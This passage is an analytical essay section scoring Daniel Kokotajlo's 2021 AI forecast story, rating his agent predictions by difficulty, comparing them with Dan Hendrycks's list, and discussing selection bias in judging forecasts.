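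Some of the claims were also bolder than others. The rough ratings below apply Spicer's difficulty scale to the agent claims, but they aren't his own scores.

| Claim | Difficulty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First libraries and bureaucracies in 2022 | 2 | People were already building prompted functions in March 2021 |
| Most apps fail in 2023 | 2 | Many new products fail |
| No faster growth in world GDP by 2026 | 2 | Economists would have expected this |
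| Expert-level Diplomacy in 2025 | 3 | Meta had worked on it since 2019, though one researcher expected it to take a decade |
| Notes-to-self that wander in 2024 | 4 | He described a particular failure in systems that hardly existed |
| Longer runs more exciting than bigger models in 2025 | 4 | In 2021, researchers were making rapid gains by enlarging models |
| Whole systems trained by RL in 2025 | 4 | He named the method as well as the result |
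| Useful assistants in 2026 | 4 | The best public models couldn't yet hold a reliable conversation |

Kokotajlo got the three safest claims right, but they deserve little credit. His claim about longer runs deserves the most, because it departed from the trend of the time and o1 appeared within months of his date. His prediction that the notes would wander also deserves some credit, since later experiments found a similar failure. His prediction of a useful assistant in 2026 is harder to score because the result depends on the task and on what "useful" means.

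Even the risky claims aren't separate successes, because each year in the story builds on the one before. Several dates will be right or wrong together, depending on whether the forecaster guessed the overall speed of progress correctly. Some of the order was nearly unavoidable. A model has to generate sensible text before its notes can be useful, and it needs a way to keep track of a task before it can do a long errand. Predicting that order took less foresight than predicting that the whole sequence would take about five years.

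Kokotajlo could extrapolate the size and cost of models from existing work, and he told Collier that he had used trends from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, among others. He had no comparable trend for how well agents would do errands, which makes the agent dates riskier and his remark about luck easier to believe.

Kokotajlo's expectations weren't unusual among people who followed the field closely. He later recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had thought the story was about right when he published it. In the same month, Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, spent half an hour on his own list of predictions. He foresaw models that would use web browsers and terminals, the windows where people type commands to a computer. Coding agents such as Claude Code work largely through terminals, so on this point Hendrycks came closer than Kokotajlo to describing the most successful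 agents of 2026.

In the introduction to his story, Kokotajlo challenged critics to produce something they wrote in 2021 that was as detailed as the story and more accurate. A half-hour list doesn't meet that standard. Naming the tools that models will use is easier than explaining why early agents will fail and what will fix them, with a date for each step. But the list suggests that Kokotajlo deserves less credit for foreseeing agents that browse the web than for his account of how they would become useful.

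Readers also returned to this story partly because it had done well, which creates a selection problem. A story from the same workshop that put useful assistants in 2023 or 2035 would probably have attracted much less attention, and if many people write detailed futures, some will get the years right by chance. The best way to guard against this is to check the reasons as well as the dates. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that longer runs and RL would make agents useful, but he wrongly expected the RL to come from games, so part of his explanation for the 2026 date was wrong even where the date was right.
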